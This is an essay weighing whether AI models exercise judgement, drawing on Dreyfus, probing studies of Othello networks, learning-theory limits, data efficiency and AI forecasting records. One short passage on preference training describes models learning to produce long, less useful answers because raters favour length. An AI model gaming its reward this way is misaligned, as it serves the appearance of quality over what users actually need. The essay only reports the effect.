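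Some of the scores seem to reflect faults in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 97.5% on the simplest American questions but 40.7% on the simplest Chinese ones, on which a model with only half a billion parameters scored 65.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute Gemini's gap to English-centred training data, but a problem with the format of its answers seems at least as likely.

The panel presumably knew it was grading machines, because every answer came from a model and the panel also annotated the models' written reasoning. No planners took the test, so it is unclear whether the same five experts would have found practical wisdom in anonymous answers from their colleagues. The models were also weak by late 2026 standards. Twenty-two were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the best performer, at about 84%, was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Deng and colleagues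 suggest that this kind of judgement may be inherently human, but a test without frontier models or human planners can't settle that.

In 2025 Peter Brodeur and colleagues reported a better-controlled comparison in medicine, using the written records of nearly 80 real patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. They gave the records to two experienced doctors and to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, and asked each for a diagnosis at several stages of care. Two other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model, and mostly couldn't tell.

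The model did better than both doctors, and its lead was largest at the first stage, when the least information was available. At that stage it gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for about two thirds of the patients, while the doctors did so for roughly half. The graders didn't know which diagnoses came from the model, so prejudice for or against machines can't have affected the grades.

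The study shows that even a model now two years old could pick out what mattered in a messy record, but not that it could have handled the whole diagnosis. Neither the model nor the two doctors saw the patients. They worked from what someone at the bedside had noticed, asked about and thought worth writing down, so that person had already exercised part of the discernment the diagnosis needed.

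## Is good performance enough to count as judgement?

In the Boston study, o1 diagnosed emergency patients from their records more accurately than two experienced doctors. Several philosophers and scientists would deny that it exercised judgement. They predict that such systems will fail where a person would not, which experiments can test. They also argue that judgement requires something no diagnosis can reveal, such as caring about the patient.

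### Dreyfus and the rulebook

Hubert Dreyfus criticised artificial intelligence from the 1960s onwards, most famously in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that experts respond directly to whole situations without applying rules, while computers can only apply rules to separate facts. If both claims are true, computers can't be experts.

To support the claim about experts, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people learn to drive. A beginner changes gear at the speeds the instructor specified. An experienced driver approaching a wet bend feels that the car is going too fast and eases off without thinking of any rule. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the brothers also described an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker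 master. The sums presumably left him little capacity for calculating moves, though the experiment tested only one player.

The claim about computers fitted the programs of the time. Engineers interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis". Dreyfus expected this to fail because a program also has to pick out the relevant facts. If it uses a rule to do that, it needs another rule for when to apply the first one, and so on without end.

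This objection does not apply to networks that learn from examples. Nobody gave AlphaGo's policy network rules for choosing a good move. The network does follow rules for multiplying numbers, much as brain cells follow the laws of chemistry, but those are not rules about Go. Dreyfus seems to have been right about why rule-based programs would disappoint, and the programs that overtook them learned in a way closer to his account of how people learn.

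When he reissued the book in 1992, he raised a different problem for networks. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and the learner may pick the wrong one. He described a network that was meant to find tanks in photographs of a forest but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story is probably a legend, but similar things do happen. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital system a chest X-ray came from, and that networks trained to detect pneumonia often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data.

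Dreyfus thought that people find the same things similar because they have similar bodies, needs and feelings, and that a machine without these would generalise in ways that seem absurd to us. This part of his argument still applies, and the evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 has no body, yet its mistakes on silhouettes overlapped with people's mistakes as much as different people's mistakes overlap with each other. It may have learned a human sense of similarity from text and pictures that people made. But several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure, which is the kind of trouble Dreyfus would probably have expected.

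### Can a machine learn what nobody can write down?

Practical wisdom, which the planning experts found missing from models' answers, is an idea from Aristotle. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people have this sensitivity to particular situations and machines lack it. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason not to shoot. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he didn't shoot an enemy soldier because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran.

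The argument is that engineers can't build such sensitivity into a machine because nobody can reduce it to rules. Wood and Rebera add that if anyone could codify these capacities, engineers could, and probably already would have.

The conclusion doesn't follow for machines that learn. People can't write down how they recognise a face, yet networks learn to do it from labelled photographs. Wood and Rebera themselves call large networks opaque, because neither users nor developers can see how they turn an input into an output. A network's skill is therefore uncodified in much the same sense as an expert's. A trained network is also a finite list of numbers, so its skill is arguably written down. But if such a list counts as a code, experts' inability to state their rules is no reason to think that human judgement can't be codified too.

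Wood and Rebera also say that nobody can train a targeting system on every factor that might affect a decision to kill. That is true, but it is true of soldiers too. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, so any judge, human or machine, has to generalise from a tiny share of the possible cases.

The philosopher John McDowell, whose work they cite, offers a better defence. He argued that only someone who shares the concerns behind a word like "kind" may be able to see what kind acts have in common. Telling a patient the truth, for example, may be kind one day and cruel the next. A machine without those concerns could learn every example it was given and still misjudge the next case. This argument resembles Dreyfus's point about similarity, and researchers can test its prediction.

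Delphi, a model that *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) mentions in its review of research on machine morality, provided an early test. Liwei Jiang and colleagues released it in 2021 after training it on about 1.7 million moral judgements by ordinary people. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong, though nobody had given it a rule about bears or bombs. But early users also got it to approve of genocide "if it makes everybody happy", so it was weak enough at identifying which facts mattered that a pleasant phrase could mislead it.

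Later models have done better at giving advice. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* cites research in which people rated language models' advice on real dilemmas above that of professional ethicists. It also cites evidence that models' decisions can depart from the moral positions they state. That gap matters because Aristotle's wise person acts well and doesn't merely give good advice. People often fail to act on their stated positions too, so a fair test would compare how often people and models do this.

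Machines may be able to learn judgement even though it is hard to reduce to rules. It is still unclear whether examples are enough to teach all of it.

### Reckoning and caring

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith accepts that learning systems are a great improvement on rule-based ones, because they keep details that a neat description such as "this is an apple" would lose. But in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that they only "reckon", meaning they manipulate the representations they receive. Judgement, in his view, also requires holding those representations accountable to the world and caring whether they are right.

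He gives the example of a coffee cup that seems to jump two inches into the air. He wouldn't believe it, because he knows that cups don't jump. He would treat the appearance as a sign of his own mistake and look for a better explanation, such as that he had blinked, somebody had knocked the desk, or there had been an earthquake.

Whether a system corrects its picture of a situation can be tested. Claude Mythos 5 mostly failed to do so when it took real websites for parts of a simulation, while GPT-6 Astra did better in the ARC-AGI-3 games by checking its predictions against the screen. Current models can therefore do this, but not reliably. Receiving only representations doesn't rule out judgement, since a brain also receives only signals from the senses. In Smith's own example, what matters is what he does when those signals make no sense.

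Care is harder to assess, but it shows partly in behaviour. People who care about being right check more carefully when a mistake would be serious. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did this poorly, since they kept answering when declining would have scored better.

Smith, however, requires more than careful behaviour. He says the system itself must be vulnerable to real threats and must "give a damn", a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland. Suppose a doctor near retirement has stopped caring about her patients but still diagnoses them well out of habit. Most people would probably say that she exercises judgement, even if they would rather see another doctor. This suggests that care is a reason to trust someone's judgement but is not required for exercising it. Smith could answer that she acquired her skill when she did care, and that a model has no such history.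 It is hard to see how diagnostic performance could settle this disagreement.

### Similar verdicts by different routes

Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies human judgement and the spread of information, argues that language models only imitate judgement, even when they reach the same verdict as a person. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, he compares a model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. He argues that people judge a claim by checking it against the world, while models continue patterns in text.

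His main evidence comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, in which Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models agreed with the rating company NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They were worse on reliable ones, and two models wrongly rejected about a third of them. They were also more likely to reject a reliable outlet if it leaned right.

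The models did nearly as well when given only an outlet's web address as they did with its homepage. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models must have relied heavily on existing associations with the outlet's name.

Loru and colleagues then asked 50 Italians with no training in fact-checking to judge Italian outlets. Each person chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the outlet was reliable. Software agents, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed the same steps for 27 of the outlets.

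Both people and agents put factual accuracy first. After that, people gave more weight to tone and writing quality, while the agents ranked openness about ownership among their top three criteria, as professional fact-checkers tend to. People's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents caught every unreliable outlet, partly because they rejected so many outlets, including 77% of those that people called reliable.

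These results don't fit the article's contrast very well. Quattrociocchi describes people who check a headline against facts and past events, but the people in the study relied on style and did no better than chance. The article also says the researchers gave the material to 50 people and six models, but the published comparison with people used agents built on one model. People, like machines, rely on known names, and Quattrociocchi himself lists the source's reputation among the things people sensibly consider.

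The study also makes a weaker claim than the article. Loru and colleagues inferred how the models made judgements from the keywords the models gave and the criteria they picked, and concluded that models "may rely on" associations between words. The article says that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place", which the experiment could not have shown.

Even if people and machines do reach their answers differently, that alone doesn't make either method fake. A proof is no less valid because a machine found it without using insights into how people think. Tim Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, leads a Cambridge group that tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he accepts that language models now prove interesting theorems without those insights.

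How a judgement is reached matters mainly because two methods that agree on familiar cases may disagree on new ones. Suppose a respected newspaper gets a new owner who fills it with invented stories. Only readers who check the stories, rather than relying on the newspaper's name, will notice. Researchers could test which method models and people use by putting false articles under a trusted name and sound articles under an unknown one.

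### Models of a board inside a network

The imitation argument also depends on a claim about what networks compute. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi and two colleagues describe text generation as a random walk from word to word, with probabilities learned from language. They conclude that a language model tracks patterns in text and does not form a model of the world.

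It is accurate to describe the network as taking a random walk, but the description leaves out how the network computes the probabilities. A program that kept a perfect record of a board game and picked each legal move at random would also take a random walk.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues investigated this with the game Othello, in which players place discs on a board and turn over their opponent's. They trained a small language-model-style network on 20 million lists of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, the moves it predicted were legal 99.99% of the time. Another copy did almost as well on games with an opening left out of its training, so it can't simply have memorised games.

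The researchers then trained a probe, a second small network that takes the first network's internal numbers as input, to classify each square as black, white or empty. It was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter when its input came from an untrained network.

A probe may find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal numbers until the probe's output for a disc switched to the other colour. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. Its lists of legal moves then contained about 0.1 errors on average, compared with about 2.7 if it had kept using the original board.

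Later studies found similar things in larger or more realistic cases. In 2024 Adam Karvonen trained a network on the written moves of real chess games. The network kept track of the board and estimated how skilled the players were, which helps to predict their next moves. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark could read the approximate locations of cities and landmarks from the internal numbers of Llama 2, a general language model. Samuel Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements produced different patterns in such numbers, and that changing the numbers could make a model treat a false statement as true. But other researchers found that some earlier methods for detecting truth from these numbers failed when they added "not" to the sentences.

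These internal models can be badly flawed. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. One network gave valid directions nearly 100% of the time, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its success rate fell to 67%. Networks trained on random journeys coped much better, probably because they had seen more than the usual routes. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues found that a network could predict the paths of planets well without learning anything like Newton's law of gravity.

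The Othello result refutes the general claim that a network trained to predict sequences can only track which items tend to follow which. The taxi result shows that good predictions don't guarantee a good internal model. To find out whether a particular network has a good internal model of a particular subject, researchers have to look inside the network or test it on unusual cases.

*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* cites work by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues in which models systematically confused what somebody believes with what is true, especially when a user said "I believe". When asked whether the user held a false belief that the user had just stated, models would often correct the belief instead of answering. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time when the belief was true and 64% when it was false. This was a weakness in the models of the time, but the large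 difference also means that GPT-4o was responding to what was true.

### Intuition as trained recognition

On the functional view, a network has intuition if it recognises patterns as reliably as an expert does. This view follows Simon's argument that intuition is recognition, which networks learn through practice with feedback. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, seems close to this view. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* quotes a Nobel speech in which he said that AI "excels at modelling human intuition rather than human reasoning".

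"Modelling" could mean having the same ability as people or only predicting what they would do. Predicting people's moves can't by itself explain AlphaGo's policy network, which improved through self-play after learning from experts' moves. The contrast with reasoning is weaker now, since models have proved conjectures that mathematicians had left open.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block challenged the idea that performance alone is enough by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It could talk like a person by looking up each reply, yet it would have no intelligence of its own. If Block is right, even perfect performance isn't enough to count as judgement.

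Nobody could build a machine that stores an answer for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of only 20 tokens, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. A real network that does well on new inputs must therefore use a more compact method, such as keeping track of the board in a game. Good performance on unfamiliar cases is strong evidence that a system does more than look up answers.

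The functional view seems right about intuition in Simon's sense. It is less convincing as a full account of judgement, which people often take to include being answerable for the result.

### Proofs and understanding

Mathematicians had a similar argument in September 2026. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal issued a joint declaration a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). Tao (2026) published the text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. In it, the medallists accept that language models can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

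A proxy is useful as long as it occurs together with the thing it stands for. People usually had to find new ideas to solve a famous problem, and others then spent years simplifying and teaching those ideas. If a company announces a proof and moves on to the next problem, that work may not happen. This is why the medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers faster could harm mathematics.

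In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) traces the idea to William Thurston, who asked in 1994 how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems.

Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. He thinks mathematicians fall on a spectrum, with some solving problems to gain understanding and others seeking understanding to solve problems, and he doesn't want to call either group wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind adds, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, replies in the same post that universities had rewarded published results over understanding long before AI arrived.

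The declaration is mostly about what people will understand. It doesn't claim that a model which proves a theorem understands nothing, and a proof alone wouldn't settle whether the model understands anything. Better evidence would be whether the model can identify the key step, simplify the proof, or use its main idea on a different problem. Teachers look for the same abilities in students.

### Facts and words

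Several of these disagreements would shrink if researchers ran the right tests, ideally with people taking them too.

| Question | Useful test |
|---|---|
| Do machines without human bodies and needs generalise as people do? | Compare their verdicts with people's on strange new cases |
| Can examples teach practical wisdom? | Have experts grade human and machine decisions blind, in cases where the usual rule gives a bad result |
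| Do models notice when their picture of a situation is wrong? | Plant contradictions in realistic tasks without warning |
| Do models judge a source by its name or by its content? | Swap the names and the articles |
| Does a model understand its own proof? | Ask it to apply the main idea to another problem |

Test results can't settle other disagreements. If "judgement" means reliably telling sound from unsound, models already exercise it in some fields. If it also requires being personally at risk or bearing moral responsibility, they probably don't, and better scores won't change that. The two sides can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether to call it judgement. Whether a model feels anything is more than a question of words, but test scores can't settle it either.

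The choice of word can still have practical effects. A hospital that wants the more accurate diagnosis needs judgement only in the functional sense. When it decides who must answer to a patient for a mistake, it needs judgement in the sense that includes responsibility. Wood and Rebera give this need for responsibility as one reason to keep people involved. A hospital that used one word for both senses might conclude that an accurate model can take over the doctor's responsibility as well as the diagnosis.

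## Will the remaining gaps between models and people persist?

Models still trail people at inventing research methods and, it seems, at interpreting unusual scenes on the road. Three well-known mathematical results limit how far any learner can generalise, but they apply to people as well as machines, so they don't show that these gaps must persist.

### What theory rules out

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem concerns averages over every possible problem. Suppose a learner has studied some yes/no cases and must predict two new ones. The answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. If all four are equally likely whatever came before, every learner gets half of the answers right on average. The same is true for any number of new cases.

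The no free lunch theorem covers people too, but people still learn from experience because the world doesn't fit the theorem's assumption that every pattern of answers is equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that under this assumption nearly all patterns are noise. The chance that a random string of yeses and noes can be described by a program at least 20 binary digits shorter than the string is at most about one in 500,000. Real data is far more regular. Neural networks also favour simple patterns, some even before training, which helps to explain why one kind of network can learn many subjects. A network may still pick the wrong simple pattern, as Dreyfus feared.

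Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study the move from old data to new. Their example is a spam filter that learned from existing users' email and now has to serve a new user. They prove that

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ × distance + error of the best shared rule

The distance depends on the rules the filter could have learned. It is twice the largest change, from the old email to the new, in how often any two of those rules disagree. If the two rules with the largest change disagree about 2% of the old email and 10% of the new, the distance is 16 points. The last term is the sum of the best single filter's error rates on both sets, say 1% on the old email and 2% on the new. If the trained filter gets 3% of the old email wrong, its error on the new email is at most 3% plus half the distance (8 points) plus 3%, or 14%,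 and may be much lower.

The proof assumes yes/no answers, a fixed set of possible rules, and emails drawn independently at random. The last term matters most when people disagree. If the old users treat newsletters as spam and the new user wants them, no shared rule works well, and the old data can't produce a good filter for the new user. Zhao gives a short proof that no method can guarantee success on kinds of cases missing from the training data. Two worlds could have the same training data but opposite correct answers elsewhere. A learner would behave identically in both, so it would be wrong in one of them.

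A doctor who moves to a country with unfamiliar diseases faces the same limit, but can ask colleagues and order tests. Machines can also look for new information. Wang and colleagues argue that no practical adjustment of a model's internal numbers can supply a fact missing from its data, such as yesterday's news. They say the model can instead search, use tools or pass the question on. Ben-David and colleagues also show how to combine many old examples with a few new ones, such as messages the new user marked as spam.

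Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, link robustness to model size. They use the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a model's output can change for each unit of change in its input. If the constant is small, a faint alteration to a picture can't change the output much. Their law is roughly

Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε ÷ σ) × √(n × d ÷ p)

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of values that describe each one, and p is the number of adjustable numbers in the model. σ² is the noise in the labels, and ε is how far the model's training error falls below that noise. About n adjustable numbers are enough to fit the examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d.

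The proof uses the fact that a smooth function is very unlikely to match random labels by luck. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p adjustable numbers can represent roughly e^p different functions. Unless p is at least about nd/L², probably none of them fits.

The law assumes that the labels contain noise, that the model fits some of it, that the model's adjustable numbers aren't enormous, and that the inputs are spread out somewhat like points on a high-dimensional sphere. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) relaxes the last condition, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker version for any bounded data. The law doesn't apply if developers stop training before the model fits the noise.

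Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model for the ImageNet photographs would need 10 to 100 billion adjustable numbers, though they called the estimate highly speculative. Robustly trained networks then had at most about a billion. Many current models exceed the estimate, so size no longer rules out robustness, but it doesn't guarantee it. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) put typos in 5% of the words in a set of exam questions. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although its reasoning usually showed that it had detected the typos. A smooth model can also do badly on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently smooth model that fits noise must do worse on altered new cases than on altered training cases.

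It is unclear whether the law's assumptions describe human learning. If they do, the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections probably give it more capacity than the law requires. A lasting gap would therefore have to come from differences in what people and machines learn from or how they learn.

### Why a gap might last

People seem to need far fewer examples than models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 100 trillion tokens, the model's total is about 500,000 times the person's.

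Perhaps evolution did the rest of the training. Dwarkesh replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, whereas frontier models take up terabytes. Larger models do learn from fewer examples, but he thinks growth can't close the gap. In a widely used formula from 2022,

prediction error = a fixed minimum + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the model's size, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. Even an infinitely large model, which would remove the middle term, would need about a tenth as much data to reach the same error. But the formula describes one way of training, so it doesn't rule out a better one.

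Comparing word counts also makes models look worse than they are, because their training covers far more languages and subjects than one person learns. A trained model can learn some new tasks quickly. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. Dwarkesh's better evidence is that developers still hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each new professional skill, while an educated person can learn a new programming language with far less help.

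A related problem is that models learn little after release. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which models play an obscure board game ten times, keeping notes as they go. A model's score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two playthroughs. At first, models' scores hardly improved with practice. An audit in July 2026 found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes, which is partly a failure of discernment. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three.

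The best models now do better on average than the median of 13 human players, though one person achieved all 21 objectives. Models improved little when the test was extended to 18 playthroughs, but Epoch AI thinks mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs. The evidence shows that models can learn from notes over a few days of play, but not that they can keep improving for months in a job.

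Lack of bodily experience probably matters for physical tasks. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and people learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours. Robots still can't do complex, open-ended work after training on millions of hours of demonstrations. But driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than people, so enough data can make up for the lack of a human body in ordinary driving. Dwarkesh also points out that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, so no single sense seems essential. They still touch and move things, though, so their example doesn't settle whether judgement needs a body at all.

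Slow feedback seems manageable, because a model can learn from thousands of old results at once, even if each took months to obtain. Mule and colleagues' small model did this when it learned to predict which research methods would work. Scarce feedback is harder to get around, because there are few examples of an event that has hardly ever happened. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, the research organisation Forethought suggests that models could create better training examples by thinking for longer. This should work best where the results can be checked.

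When a goal is hard to score, developers can partly get around the problem by asking people which of two answers is better. People can often make that choice even if they couldn't write an ideal answer. But the model learns whatever predicts their choices, which may not be quality. Zhao gives the example of raters who prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. Training can then reward length, and the model produces long answers that are less useful. Better raters would help, but even the best may misjudge a research idea whose value won't be clear for ten years.

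### Do models lag where human intuition fails?

Kahneman and Klein trust intuition only where the cues are regular and people get quick, clear feedback. The evidence only partly supports the expectation that models, if they learn as people do, would lag furthest behind people where these conditions are missing.

| Task | Regular cues and quick feedback? | Best models tested, beside people |
|---|---|---|
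| Chess and Go | Yes | Far ahead, with rare weaknesses |
| Unfamiliar video games | Yes | Ahead of the median player |
| Experiments with a visible score | Mostly | Ahead of the best expert |
| Pictures rebuilt as mosaics | Yes | Behind the best person in 2025 |
| Inventing a training method | Partly | Well behind one successful invention |
| World events months ahead | No | About level with professionals |

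Forecasting is the clearest exception, because models have nearly caught up with people even though the cues are unreliable and feedback is slow. These conditions also make a task harder for people, as they did for Goldberg's clinicians, so they don't necessarily widen the gap. Mosaics are the opposite exception, because models lagged on them even though a developer could easily produce millions with correct labels. The models probably lagged because they had seen few such pictures.

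The research results fit the idea better, but the studies with poorer feedback also compared models against a higher human standard. A proper test would give people and models the same task, hide the score from half of each group, and measure whether people's or models' results worsen more.

### How past predictions turned out

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) records that it took until 1997. IBM's Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, so its success did little to confirm Simon's view that machines could recognise good moves as masters do.

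Sceptics made the opposite mistake. Dreyfus dismissed the chess programs of 1965 as too weak even for amateur play, and lost to a chess program two years later. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a century or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take another ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

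Collections of predictions can support either view, depending on which predictions they include. The Archive includes only optimistic predictions that failed or remain open. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of its five settled forecasts as misses, including one that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, but it covers the most prominent predictions. The annual State of AI Report grades all its own forecasts. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not.

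Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, reviewed recent forecasts more broadly in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, since what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

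| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Solving a major open mathematical problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

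Todd thinks he underestimated progress partly because he expected a recent acceleration to fade. He had also assumed that solving hard problems with known answers was much easier than having new insights.

These misses are not independent, since one unexpected acceleration could have caused them all. Most of the forecasts also concern tests with clear answers rather than research taste or practical wisdom. Forecasters did better over a shorter period. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for three other tests were also fairly close, but the forecast for Cybench, a computer security test, was 20 points too low.

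One recent disagreement was about how soon AI would match human judgement in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. Cowen was much closer, since the best systems reached rough parity with superforecasters in 2026.

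### What trend lines can and cannot show

A rising score on an unchanged test shows that models are getting better at that test. How fast the score rises can be a misleading measure of progress, because scores usually rise slowly near zero and again near 100%. Todd points out that going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Near 100%, mistakes in the answer key may hide further improvement.

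Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that, within months, models now score near the maximum on tests designed to last for years. Test developers then write harder ones, often choosing tasks that current models fail. A low score on a new test therefore doesn't mean that models have got worse or that progress has stopped. Because people will keep writing tests that models fail, there will always be some measured gap, even if the tasks become less important.

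Changing an existing test can also make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Epoch AI used to average the last playthroughs of its board game but now takes the better of the final two. If a model is equally likely to complete 8 or 12 objectives, its average is 10, but the better of two attempts averages 11. Epoch AI later banned a card after GPT-6 Astra found a powerful way to use it, which the top human player had also used.

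The time models take to do well on successive tests is a more useful clue. They took about five years on the first ARC puzzles but only six months on ARC-AGI-3. Yet developers now spend far more money and may train on similar puzzles, so the shorter time doesn't prove that models are learning other unfamiliar tasks faster. The apparent speed of progress also depends on the unit. In TasteVal, progress looks several times faster when measured by processor time saved than by final scores.

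### What researchers expect next

In 2025 Todd argued that the methods behind recent progress would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. This is evidence that models will keep improving on tasks that developers can measure. A sharp slowdown on several unchanged tests would count against his view if scores were still well below the maximum and spending on computing power kept growing.

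Forethought accepts that AI will probably still generalise less well than people, and need more examples, when it first matches them at AI research. Forethought expects data shortages to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. For example, if three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they will take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each would still come faster than the last. This assumes the percentage slowdown stays about the same at each step. The forecast would look wrong if AI did more and more of the research but each comparable improvement took longer than the last.

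Dwarkesh thinks common office tasks can be automated despite the data problem, because developers can train a model once and use it billions of times. He doubts that larger versions of current models will ever learn as efficiently as people, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. That bet is a poor test of his argument, since cheaper software could raise demand for engineers even if models learned efficiently. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) contains a better test, a prediction that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without an upgrade to the model. If that happened in several unrelated jobs, Dwarkesh's case for a lasting gap would be much weaker.

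In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events. They reasoned that much of the remaining error comes from chance, which leaves little room for improvement. The near ties in Metaculus's 2026 contests fit this prediction. A clear AI lead over professional teams on political questions, across several seasons, would count against it.
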